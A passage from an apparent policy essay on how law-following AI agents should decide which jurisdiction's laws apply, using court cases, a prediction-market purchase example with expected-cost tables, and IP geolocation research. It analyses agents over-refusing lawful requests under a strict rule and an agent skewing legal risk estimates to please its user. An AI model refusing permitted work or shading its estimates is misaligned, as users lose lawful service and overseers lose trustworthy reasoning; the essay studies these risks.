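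Google then sued in California. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. He relied on Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for what others publish, and did not rule on Google's arguments about free speech and comity. Equustek had not filed an opposition.

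Section 230 protected Google but did not require it to link to Datalink, so Google could satisfy both countries' laws by removing the links, which it had already done. When Google asked the British Columbia court to lift its order, the court refused in 2018 because the American ruling did not require Google to break US law. Proskauer (2017), a law firm's post on the case, quotes the distinction between a limit on a party's rights and "being required to violate the law".

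European courts have given national judges more discretion. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google for removing links under the "right to be forgotten" from only some versions of its search engine. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law requires a search engine to remove such links across the EU but not worldwide, although national authorities may order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*, decided the same year, the court ruled that EU law did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove worldwide a post that insulted an Austrian politician, as long as the order respected international law.

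Australia's leading case concerned an 11-second video of a man stabbing a bishop in a Sydney church. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, told X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing the video. X blocked the posts for Australian IP addresses, but the commissioner wanted them removed everywhere because people in Australia could still see them through a VPN.

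In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett agreed that the statute protects everyone physically in Australia, whatever their IP address, but refused to extend a temporary order against X because it would in effect let the commissioner decide what people worldwide could see. Both sides' experts on US law agreed that an American court would not enforce such an order. The commissioner soon dropped the case, as The Conversation reported.

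Svantesson (2024), in *Global content orders*, uses "scope of jurisdiction" to mean the appropriate geographical scope of an order, and describes Australia's record on it as mixed. Decisions elsewhere also differ. In October 2019 the Delhi High Court ordered platforms to remove defamatory material worldwide if it was uploaded from India, but only to block it in India if it was uploaded from abroad. In 2025 a tribunal in British Columbia fined X 100,000 Canadian dollars for blocking an intimate image only in Canada.

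An agent that obeys every law that may apply might give regulators more than these courts did. Justice Kennett found that X could easily have justified removing the video everywhere and would have broken no US law by doing so. An agent that treated Australian law as one that "may apply" to viewers in Ohio would therefore have had to remove the video for them too. The developer has to use rulings like this one to remove laws from the agent's list of laws as well as to add them.

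### American sanctions and the EU blocking statute

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 to protect European companies from sanctions that the United States said covered their business with other countries. In 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, the EU added further US sanctions on Iran to the statute's list. Article 5 forbids EU companies from complying with the listed US laws. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

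In November 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, which was on a US sanctions list. Telekom gave no reason. Its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, where it risked penalties for doing business with the bank. Bank Melli sued in Germany, and the court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

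The court ruled in December 2021 that Article 5 applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A company may normally end a contract without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests that it was complying with the sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason, and if it can't, the termination is void. The court allowed an exception, under which national judges must consider whether keeping the contract in force would expose the company to disproportionate losses. It counts against the company if it never asked the Commission for permission.

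The intersection rule is risky for a European company because the ruling depends on the company's reason. Suppose Telekom had told an agent to manage its contracts and obey every law that may apply, and had named the US sanctions among those laws. If the agent ended Bank Melli's contracts, its instructions and activity log would show why, and Telekom could hardly claim another reason. An EU company that uses the rule should exclude the listed American laws from it, or require the agent to escalate any case that involves them.

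### When courts excuse a company that breaks one of two laws

American courts often order parties to produce documents that another country's law protects. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French statute forbidding such disclosure does not take away an American court's power to order it. Judges consider how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the documents originated, whether the information is available another way, and which country's interests would suffer more.

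A court that can order disclosure may still be lenient about the penalty for not complying. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company produced many documents but could not hand over others because of Swiss secrecy law. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have dismissed the company's case over the missing documents, because the company had tried in good faith to comply. But in the 1980s, a court fined the Bank of Nova Scotia $25,000 a day, for a total of $1.825 million, for delay in producing records from the Cayman Islands for a US grand jury. An appeals court upheld the fine after finding that the bank had not made a good-faith effort to comply.

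One country may punish a person for obeying another's law. In 2007 France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine against a French lawyer who had sought information for use in a Californian lawsuit. Article 48 of the GDPR creates a similar risk for personal data, because a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending data out of the EU unless the order rests on an international agreement. A company may still have another legal ground for the transfer.

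Courts are more sympathetic to conduct that foreign law requires than to conduct it merely allows. The London reinsurers in Goldsmith's example could have obeyed both American and English law by stopping, so the Supreme Court found no conflict between the two. But in 2021, a US appeals court ordered the dismissal of a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices.

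Some apparent conflicts disappear on a closer reading. In May 2025 a US judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally delete. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, but with an exception for data needed for legal claims. It is arguable whether the exception covers claims in a US court, but an agent that read only the general rule would conclude too soon that it could not obey both the order and the GDPR.

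When no action complies with every law that may apply, the agent cannot use the rule to decide what to do. An agent that stops and lets Friday's deadline pass has chosen to break the American order. A person has to decide which penalty to risk, and the agent should escalate early enough for that person to ask a court for more time, narrow the request or seek permission abroad. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law sometimes obliges human agents to ask their principal for clarification.

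### How AI developers deal with differing state laws

The intersection rule works best for state AI laws because many of them have similar requirements. California gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. A developer that reports every such incident to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for Canadian organisations that use AI, calls this approach "prudent compliance" and recommends it where the division of powers between governments is unclear. It found that most Canadian AI requirements add to one another rather than conflict, and argues that meeting all of them costs less than working out the legal minimum. That is plausible for reports and audits, which take the company some work, but less so for an agent's purchases, because the user loses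 something each time the agent refuses to buy.

Developers also respond in other ways. In 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as meeting the state's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The makers of Ash, a therapy chatbot, stopped offering it in Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act.

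Congress could shorten the list of candidates by displacing these laws, but by early December 2026 it had not done so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a year of attempts to displace them without a statute. The December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on the lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

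In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would make leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers national. In exchange, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would restrict state laws for three years. The Institute for Law & AI thought a similar bill with narrower preemption would be an excellent first step. In July, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

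On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal bill would survive and weaker ones would give way. This would hardly help an agent that obeys every law, because it would still have to follow the stricter state laws, and the weaker ones would not restrict it further even if they stayed in force. The FRONTIER Act would also leave in place general laws and rules for deployers and users, so it would not affect Nevada's gambling statute or California's rule on recorded calls. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect state AI laws to continue to differ, though they think a federal standard is possible.

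### Does the strictest state end up legislating for everyone?

The main objection to the rule is that one restrictive state can prevent the agent from doing something anywhere. Suppose each state has a 2% chance of forbidding a given kind of act, independently of the others. If the laws of five states may apply, the chance that all of them permit the act is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90%. With fifty states, it is only 36%. States copy one another's laws, so the true figure would probably be higher, but adding states would still reduce the number of acts open to the agent.

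Obeying every law that may apply could also restrict an agent more than any single state's law does. If one state allows online betting but not wine deliveries and another does the reverse, an agent that obeys both can do neither, although neither legislature chose to ban both.

US constitutional law only partly protects against this. Baker McKenzie notes that courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce outweighs its local benefits. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs born to tightly confined sows, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. Those farmers can still sell non-compliant pork in Ohio, whereas a developer that applied California's rule to every user would extend it further than California did.

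Defenders of the rule can limit it to grave or irreversible acts:

> Before an act that the user cannot undo, the agent must check every law on its list and escalate if any of them forbids the act.

Obeying every law that may apply is a good rule for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting records, publishing an accusation or wiring a large sum to a stranger, where waiting a day for a lawyer usually does little harm. The agent could still order printer paper without checking every state's laws. People can also agree more easily on whether an action is reversible than on how serious it is. Texas and New York, for example, both regard prescribing abortion pills as a serious matter, but for opposite reasons.

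Limiting the rule to irreversible acts doesn't solve the problem when refusing is irreversible too. A patient whose agent declines to book an abortion appointment may miss the period in which she can lawfully have one, and a tenant whose agent declines to file an appeal may miss the deadline. Refusing in such cases can do as much damage as acting, so a developer who adopts this limit should apply the rule only where the user can safely wait.

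### The football contract under every law

Under this rule, the agent refuses the Las Vegas user's order because Nevada may enforce its ban. The agent needn't consider the other four states or decide whether Kalshi is right about preemption. No law requires anyone to buy a football contract, so not buying one is always lawful for the user. The rule may be harder for the exchange to follow if, as Kalshi has argued, federal rules require it to serve traders in Nevada.

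When the user flies home to Newark, the agent no longer has to consider Nevada law, and a federal injunction protects the exchange in New Jersey. But the developer is still in California and the exchange is still in New York, where the gambling regulator has told Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts. If both states' laws "may apply", the agent refuses again. It would refuse every other user too, because every order has the same developer and exchange, so two states would determine what people in the other forty-eight could buy through the agent.

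A developer can avoid this by listing only the states whose gambling statutes plausibly cover the particular order. Nevada's statute clearly covers a bet from a Las Vegas hotel, while it is much less clear that New York's covers a purchase by someone in Newark. But somebody then has to read each statute and judge how plausibly it applies, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

If an agent tried to obey every law that may apply without first working out which laws those are, it would refuse even a bet with a licensed Nevada sportsbook, because its developer is in California, where sports betting is illegal. A user staying at a Nevada casino hotel could lawfully place the same bet in person downstairs.

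## The view that an agent should weigh which law applies

If the user in Las Vegas phoned a lawyer, the lawyer would not list every state that might object to the bet. A good one would judge which statutes probably cover the order and what a mistake would cost, check anything that was quick to check, and then give advice. On the fourth view, an agent should work the same way:

Before deciding whether to place an order, the agent must estimate how likely each state's law is to forbid it and how serious the consequences of a breach would be. It must then place the order, ask the user, escalate or refuse.

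Careful people already weigh which law applies. They often have to decide before the law is settled, and most of their decisions never reach a court. A company would never sell in another state if it waited for every dispute over jurisdiction to end, but ignoring those disputes would eventually get it into legal trouble.

Weighing also lets the agent use the simpler rules where they work. The user's location is a good guide to whether Nevada's gambling statute applies, and a contract clause is a good guide to who pays when printer paper arrives late. Unlike an agent that must obey every law that may apply, an agent that weighs can treat a 1% chance that Virginia law forbids the order differently from a 90% chance that Nevada law does.

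### A car crash in Ontario

American judges have argued for decades about how to weigh which law applies in private lawsuits. *Babcock v. Jackson*, a New York case, shows how much the outcome depends on the method.

In September 1960 Georgia Babcock, who lived in Rochester, New York, went to Ontario for the weekend in a car driven by William Jackson, also of Rochester. Jackson drove into a stone wall, seriously injuring Babcock. She sued him in New York, where a passenger could sue a careless driver, but an Ontario statute barred such claims by passengers who had not paid for the ride.

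Under the traditional place-of-wrong rule, a court applies the law of the place where the injury happened. That was Ontario, so Babcock would lose. The rule is easy to apply, but the result depends on which side of the border the wall was on.

The law professor Brainerd Currie thought judges should consider each law's purpose, which is the idea behind interest analysis. New York's rule compensated injured passengers, and Babcock was a New Yorker. Ontario's statute protected drivers and insurers from passengers who colluded with the driver to collect insurance money, but neither Jackson nor his insurer was from Ontario, so only New York had a reason to apply its law. Currie called this a "false conflict", and according to Transnational Litigation Blog, all courts resolve false conflicts by applying the interested state's law. If neither state has an interest, most courts that use interest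 analysis apply their own law.

The Second Restatement, published in 1971, gives judges a list of contacts to consider. For torts, section 145 lists the place of injury, the place of the conduct, the parties' homes and the place where their relationship was centred. For contracts that don't name a governing law, section 188 lists the places of contracting, negotiation and performance, the location of the subject matter and the parties' homes. The judge weighs these contacts in light of section 6, whose factors include the policies of the interested states, the parties' justified expectations and the predictability of the result. In Babcock's case, two contacts are with Ontario and two with New York, so counting them doesn't decide which law applies. But the issue is whether one New Yorker may sue another, and New York has the stronger connection to that issue.

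The American Law Institute is drafting a Third Restatement with firmer rules. ALI's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026) reported that members approved further parts in May 2026, including material on contracts and agency. Under the draft, a court first determines which states' laws reach the facts, reading each law as that state's courts do. If more than one law reaches them and the results differ, the court ranks the laws, using a fixed rule for that kind of case where the draft provides one. The drafters based these rules on how modern courts decide such cases. For example, when the driver and the passenger come from the same state, these courts usually apply that state's law to decide whether the passenger may sue.

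The first step can be harder than it looks because courts can read the same words differently. New York and Minnesota both had statutes making a car's owner liable for accidents when someone else drove the car "in this state". New York's courts decided that their statute also covers accidents elsewhere, as long as somebody has used the car in New York. Minnesota's courts limited theirs to accidents in Minnesota, so an agent that read only the two statutes would get one of them wrong.

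In 1963 New York's highest court applied New York law and let Babcock sue. If Jackson had lived in Ontario, New York would still have had an interest in compensating Babcock, but Ontario would have had an interest in protecting Jackson. Currie called this a true conflict.

| Method used by a court in New York | Both from New York | Passenger from New York, driver from Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Place of wrong | Ontario law, so she cannot sue | Ontario law, so she cannot sue |
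| Interest analysis | New York law, so she can sue | New York law, because the court applies its own |
| Second Restatement | New York law, so she can sue | Probably Ontario law, where the crash happened and the driver lives |
| Draft Third Restatement | New York law, so she can sue | Probably Ontario law, for the same reasons |

Since an agent acts before anybody has sued, it must also estimate where somebody would sue. The probability that a law L will govern is:

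P(L) = the sum, over every court f, of P(suit in f) × P(f applies L)

Suppose an agent is planning this trip for the driver from Ontario and can pay $5 for insurance against a claim by the passenger. Suppose also that any suit has a 60% chance of being brought in New York, before a judge who follows Currie and would apply New York law, and a 40% chance of being brought in Ontario, where the judge would apply Ontario law. If one such trip in 10,000 ends in an injury worth $200,000, the expected claim is 0.0001 × 0.6 × $200,000, or $12. This is more than the insurance costs, so the agent should buy it, and it can decide this without settling which choice-of-law method is right.

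### What carries over to gambling law

Only the first of the draft's two steps, deciding whether each state's law applies, works for regulation. An agent can use each state's case law to assess whether Nevada's gambling statute covers a purchase and whether New Jersey's does. The second step, ranking the laws that apply, fails because no court will rank the two statutes if both cover the purchase.

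In a contract dispute, one law governs each issue, so the probabilities of the candidate laws add up to 100%. For gambling statutes, the total can be more than 100%, because several may bind the same order, or much less, because possibly none does.

The agent also needs a separate estimate for each kind of law, even for a single purchase. New York law almost certainly decides what the exchange owes on the football contract, but that doesn't settle whether a Nevada prosecutor can object.

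### Proposals for agents that judge the law themselves

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to find the applicable laws, reason about them, keep up with changes to them and even consult lawyers in hard cases. Legal scholars once assumed that making software obey the law meant translating a few fixed rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that agents should have to obey every law, and observe that refraining from murder matters much more than refraining from jaywalking.

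They leave open how an agent should decide whether an act is probably illegal. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which ties its decisions to an existing authority. Federal judges already do this when a state's law is unclear, by predicting what the state's highest court would decide. This is called an "Erie guess", after a 1938 Supreme Court case.

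A judge making such a guess must not consider whether a swing justice is easy to bribe. O'Keefe and colleagues would likewise bar an agent from calling an act lawful on the grounds that the agent could hide the evidence or persuade the president to issue a pardon, since neither would make the act legal.

For the football contract, an agent that predicts courts must first decide which court to predict, because a federal judge in Nevada would currently let the state enforce its ban and one in New Jersey would not. An agent that relies on its own reading of the law instead needs a method of interpretation. The Institute for Law & AI's workshop report raises the question of whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who goes by a statute's wording, or a purposivist, who goes by its aim. A very literal reader will tend to agree with the Third Circuit that the contract is a swap, and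 a reader who gives more weight to context and history will tend to agree with the Ninth. A developer who sets the agent's method of interpretation may therefore have chosen a side in the Kalshi dispute without considering it.

Kolt and colleagues address jurisdiction more directly, suggesting that a system could draw on real-time geolocation, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that specify a jurisdiction. It could look up the law in regularly updated databases for each jurisdiction, and the developer could include jurisdictional rules in its instructions. They warn that the location of third parties and the nature of the act make jurisdiction harder to determine, and they want researchers to test how accurately systems do this.

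In the running example, geolocation indicates Nevada, the user's account details indicate New Jersey, and the exchange's contract names New York. Each item bears on a different legal question, so more data of these kinds would not resolve the disagreement. A developer should specify which evidence counts for which kind of law before the agent weighs it.

### A rule for acting, asking, escalating and refusing

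The agent's choice depends on a few quantities. For each candidate law i, let pᵢ be the probability that the law covers the act, is valid and forbids it. Let cᵢ be the cost of breaking that law. The expected cost of acting is then:

A = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Let R be what the user loses if the agent refuses. If the agent can only act or refuse, it should act when A is smaller than R.

When the agent judges how serious a breach would be, it should count penalties for the developer as well as the user, harm to the people whom the law protects, and how much it can undo. The agent can resell a football contract within minutes and recover most of the money, but it cannot take back a leaked medical record. Reselling doesn't undo the offence of placing the bet, so the penalty still counts. The agent should not treat a breach as less serious because the authorities are unlikely to notice it. Otherwise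 it will learn to break the law wherever enforcement is weak, much like the agent that counts on hiding evidence.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the user would pay $20 rather than miss the football bet, and breaking any one state's gambling law costs $100.

| State | Chance that its law forbids the order if the user is in Las Vegas | The same chance if the user is in Newark |
|---|---|---|
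| Nevada | 90% | 0% |
| New Jersey | 1% | 3% |
| New York | 3% | 3% |
| California | 1% | 1% |
| Virginia | 1% | 1% |
| **Expected cost of acting** | **$96** | **$8** |

The agent refuses the order from Las Vegas, because $96 is more than $20, and places the order from Newark, because $8 is less. New Jersey's 3% covers the chance that the Supreme Court reverses the Third Circuit and the state then penalizes purchases made while the injunction was in force. The rule also gives a different answer from obeying every law that may apply, which led the agent to refuse both orders.

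Now suppose the agent doesn't know where the user is. The phone is not sharing its position, and a calendar entry suggests a 30% chance of Las Vegas and a 70% chance of Newark. Acting blindly has an expected cost of 0.3 × $96 + 0.7 × $8, or $34.40. Refusing costs $20. The agent can also ask. Let D be the cost of asking, including any delay, q the probability that the answer rules the purchase out, and A′ the remaining risk if it doesn't:

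cost of asking = D + qR + (1 − q)A′

If the question costs the user 50 cents' worth of attention, this comes to $0.50 + 0.3 × $20 + 0.7 × $8, or $12.10. Asking is the best choice until the delay costs about $8.40, which could happen if the game is about to start and the price is moving.

Escalation works the same way, except that a lawyer or someone at the developer answers, and an hour of their time costs more than the bet is worth. It makes sense when many orders raise the same question. If a lawyer charges $4,000 to read a statute and the answer covers 10,000 orders, the fee comes to 40 cents per order. The developer can store the answer with a date and have the agent escalate again only when the law changes.

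| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The expected cost of a breach is less than the user would lose by waiting or by a refusal | The order from Newark |
| Ask the user | A fact is missing and the user knows it | Whether the user is in Nevada |
| Escalate | A person can clarify the law, or has authority to accept the risk, and there is time | How Virginia treats a server that passes on bets |
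| Refuse | The risk is too high and nobody can reduce it in time | The order from Las Vegas |

Escalating a legal question to a person won't always produce more information. No lawyer can say how the Supreme Court will interpret "swap", so the person asked can only decide whether to take the risk. Users can risk their own money, but they have no authority to accept the risk of a criminal charge against the developer.

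Sometimes it is safest for an agent to act first and escalate afterwards. Suppose a tenant's appeal is due at midnight, and it is unclear whether an agent that files it would be practising law without a licence in the tenant's state. The tenant can withdraw an appeal the next morning but cannot file one late. A developer could let the agent file the appeal and immediately alert a lawyer, provided the developer has already accepted the legal risk to itself.

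The arithmetic also needs a ceiling. If the user in Las Vegas would pay $500 to place the bet, the formula approves it, because $500 is more than $96. The agent would then be selling permission to break Nevada law to anyone keen enough. This resembles Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only for its material consequences. *Superintelligence and Law* contrasts him with the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "internal point of view", from which people treat the law as a standard for their own conduct. A developer can include some of that attitude by adding a sentence to the constraint:

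> If one state's law more probably than not forbids the order, the agent must refuse or escalate, whatever the user would gain.

Below that level, the agent is weighing a real doubt about whether the law forbids the order, but above it the agent would mostly be weighing whether breaking the law is worthwhile.

The probabilities may be biased. An agent trained to please its user has a reason to lower an inconvenient probability from 30% to 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues want some way to distinguish a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalization. As a precaution, a separate component could estimate the probabilities without information about how much the user wants the purchase.

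### One severe penalty

In October, Utah charged Kalshi's co-founders with felonies, so it is optimistic to assume that every breach costs $100. Suppose Virginia made it a felony to relay a bet from a server in the state, and the developer put the cost of that breach at $100,000. If the probability that Virginia's law forbids the order stays at 1%, the expected cost of acting for the user in Newark rises from $8 to $1,007, and the agent refuses.

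The other states contribute $7 of this, which leaves $13 of the user's $20. The agent could place the order only if the probability for Virginia were below $13 ÷ $100,000, or about one in 7,700. Nobody can estimate the reach of a statute that precisely. A lawyer can tell an unlikely reading from a likely one, but can't tell a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-10,000 chance.

Virginia law then in effect blocks every small purchase, and an agent that weighs the law behaves like one that obeys every law that may apply. The same happens with any act that benefits the user a little but carries a catastrophic penalty somewhere. Weighing differs most from obeying every law when penalties are moderate or the user has a lot to lose from a refusal.

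The developer still has two good options. One is to have a lawyer read Virginia's statute once for all 10,000 orders. If the lawyer has a 99% chance of ruling out the felony, the expected cost per order is $0.40 + 0.99 × $7 + 0.01 × $20, or about $7.50, compared with $20 for refusing. The other is to move the browser out of Virginia, which removes the risk without deception because the orders no longer leave from there. Routing an order through New Jersey to make a user in Las Vegas appear to be at home would only disguise the user's location, and Nevada's statute would still apply.

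### Why should anyone accept the agent's guess?

A regulator can disregard an agent's estimate. Ignorance of the law is rarely a defence to a crime, and a well-reasoned estimate of 8% won't help a user whom New Jersey later penalizes. According to the workshop report, one advantage of law over morality is that legal disputes have "established processes for authoritatively resolving" them. An agent's estimate is not one of those processes, and there may be none for a dispute between two countries.

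An agent's estimate of which law applies doesn't bind a court, but neither does a lawyer's opinion, and clients rely on those every day. The estimate only has to be good enough to choose between acting and waiting. However, clients can sue a careless lawyer, and the lawyer's file shows what the lawyer read. An agent's developer should keep a comparable record of the laws the agent considered, the rulings behind each estimate and the dates of those rulings. This record may help when a court decides remedies, as the brokers' possible reliance on Georgia law did in the case about recorded calls.

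### When every agent makes the same guess

Suppose 1,000 people ask 1,000 different lawyers whether they may buy the contract from Virginia, and each lawyer has a 30% chance of being wrong. About 300 people will get bad advice, and the disagreement among the lawyers will be visible. If all 1,000 people instead use agents built on one model with the same error rate, there is a 30% chance that they all get bad advice, with no conflicting answers. *Superintelligence and Law* describes a related danger for agents that draft laws or judicial opinions. Developers are likely to build these agents on a handful of base models, so the agents' decisions could be highly correlated, producing a "legal monoculture".

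When agents make purchases, their guesses about which law applies can start to replace court rulings. If the leading agents all decided that New Jersey's law was too risky, Kalshi could lose most of its customers there despite winning in the Third Circuit, and it would have no order to appeal. If they all treated trading as legal in Virginia, millions of people might hold contracts before a Virginia judge considered the question, and the judge would be under pressure not to invalidate those contracts. Test cases would also become rarer if agents avoided disputed purchases, since courts usually consider a disputed law only after somebody has acted. *Law-Following AI* concedes that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve.

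Tying agents to court rulings also carries a risk, because a single district judge could change the law for every law-following agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues describe this scenario and suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. The Nevada litigation illustrates the risk, since one trial judge granted Kalshi an injunction and dissolved it seven months later.

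A developer can reduce the problem by having the agent follow existing rulings in the places they cover, even where it reads the law differently, so that it adds nothing to the dispute between the Third and Ninth Circuits. This doesn't help in Virginia, where there is no appeals court ruling to follow. Developers could publish the reading their agent uses there by default and let the businesses that deploy it choose a different defensible reading, so that one company's reading doesn't become the law in practice.

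### The cost of obeying too well

Participants at the Institute for Law & AI's workshop discussed how people chafe at perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators often write broad rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively. If every agent applied such rules every time, some of the rules would restrict people far more than anyone intended. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never breaks the speed limit, even in a medical emergency.

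Weighing helps with part of this. The harm of breaking a speed limit is small compared with the loss of a passenger's life, so the agent can take a doubtful case to a person, or act if there is no time. But the ceiling and the rule against discounting weakly enforced laws both make the agent stricter than most people are. Dropping them for gambling or privacy law would be a mistake, because there the harm falls on others or the user may regret the purchase. A developer could reasonably relax them for minor rules that officials openly let people break, but should list those rules in writing rather than leave the agent to guess which laws matter.

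An agent may also refuse some groups more often than others. The workshop report describes an agent that learns, without instruction, that men commit more violent crime than women and so refuses a man's request that it would accept from a woman. Similarly, an agent deciding which law applies might infer where users live from their names or languages, and so refuse more orders from some ethnic groups than from others. If the agent can ask users where they live, leaving names and languages out of its estimate reduces accuracy only slightly.

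### Laws that an agent should not help to enforce

Kolt and colleagues hold that a robustly aligned AI system would clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that harms a minority too weak to challenge it. An agent that picks which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. Kolt and colleagues mention universal human rights in international law as a possible standard for that choice.

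Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects to using the law as a stable substitute for a society's values, because legal systems coexist and may conflict. On this view, an agent that follows the purpose of a law as well as its wording still has to make moral judgments. For example, Texas and New York each have a law on abortion pills that many people in the other state consider unjust, and an agent cannot judge how bad it would be to break either one without deciding whom that would harm.

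Choice of law offers two precedents for such judgments. A US court may decline to apply another state's law that offends a deep-rooted policy of its own state. A few states also let judges consider which of the competing laws is better, although critics quoted by Transnational Litigation Blog doubt that judges should make that choice. In both cases, the judge belongs to a particular state and answers to its higher courts. An agent serving users in Texas and New York has no home state whose policy it could apply, and its developer's views on abortion are a poor substitute. Outside the extreme cases, the agent should therefore escalate such a conflict to someone accountable for the decision, early enough for a patient to find another way to get care.

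## How well an agent or a website can tell where a user is

An agent that weighs which law applies needs to estimate the user's location. In the football example, a calendar entry led it to estimate only a 30% chance that the user was in Las Vegas. An exchange such as Kalshi also needs to estimate where the user is, and usually starts with the IP address. Geolocation, which means estimating where a device or person is, works fairly well for telling countries apart but is much less reliable for telling Nevada from Arizona. It can fail completely when an agent's server connects to the website on the user's behalf.

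### From an IP address to a place

An IP address contains no coordinates. The companies that sell location databases infer a place from several kinds of evidence.

An agent or a website can start with registry records. Five regional registries hand out IP addresses in blocks, called prefixes, and publish who holds each block and in which country. The holder may use the addresses somewhere else. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) describes a filter at Vodafone's German network, which gives out the address of one of its gateways mainly to devices that appear to be in Germany. The filter occasionally let through requests from as far away as Kazakhstan and Japan. Many of these requests came from addresses registered in Germany, though a commercial database placed them abroad.

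Network operators can also publish where they use their addresses. Kline, Duleba and colleagues (2020), in *RFC 8805 on A Format for Self-Published IP Geolocation Feeds*, set out a simple format for these files, known as geofeeds. A line might look like this:

> 198.51.100.0/24,US,US-NV,Las Vegas,

A geofeed is a file in which a network operator lists the locations of its IP addresses. One entry, for example, places a block of 256 addresses in Las Vegas. The operator should know its own network best, but it may publish a mistake or forget to update the file. *Geoflaw* (Gasser and Beverly, 2026) reports on a weekly collection of every geofeed the researchers could find from August to November 2026. By the end, the files covered 1.6 million prefixes, or blocks of addresses. Each week 12–20% of the links failed, about one in five files broke the format, and none carried the cryptographic signature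 that would let a reader authenticate it. Files gave seriously different locations for only 3,800 prefixes, about 0.2% of the total. In one such conflict, one file gave Singapore and another gave Sydney, with a garbled extra line for Hong Kong.

Delay measurements provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. A signal in optical fibre covers about 204 km per millisecond, so if a message takes 4 milliseconds to travel from a measuring machine to a device and back, the device is at most 2 milliseconds, or 408 km, away. Measurements from several machines narrow down the area. A quick reply to a machine in Las Vegas therefore rules out New Jersey. But even a 1-millisecond round trip allows a distance of 102 km, so it can't rule out Arizona, which is less than 50 km from Las Vegas.

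A commercial database combines this evidence and assigns one location to each range of IP addresses. When the evidence is poor, it may return a default location. *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) traced odd results to default locations in Kansas for American addresses and Stockholm for European ones. A website that read only the state and ignored the database's measure of uncertainty could treat users across the country as if they were in Kansas. Ranges are also transferred to new holders, and some databases keep listing the old location for weeks or months.

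Even a correct entry can mean different things. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that considers the internet's long-term design, held a workshop on these problems in December 2025. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026) lists four possible meanings: where the user is, where traffic leaves the network, where the network's equipment is, and which jurisdiction regulates the network. Geofeeds have no field to show which one the operator meant. Nevada's gambling statute depends on where the user is, but an exchange that buys a database may be getting the place where traffic leaves the network.

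### Measured accuracy

*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of ordinary connections. It compared four databases with 37,302 observations from 175 countries. Some observations came from volunteers who host small measuring devices and report the devices' locations, and others came from schools with known coordinates. The databases placed fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. The median error was 3–16 km on fixed connections and 179–207 km on mobile networks, depending on the database. An error as large as the mobile median can place a Las Vegas phone in California, Arizona or Utah.

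Accuracy also depended on the continent. In Europe, 9–20% of the estimates were more than 100 km out, compared with 53–61% in Asia and 66–72% in Africa. The databases tend to use larger address ranges in poorer regions and give every address in a range the same location. Nabi and colleagues left out any address that appeared at more than one school, because many customers may share it and the test needed a known location for each address. Shared addresses are common on mobile networks, so a website's error rate there may be higher than these figures.

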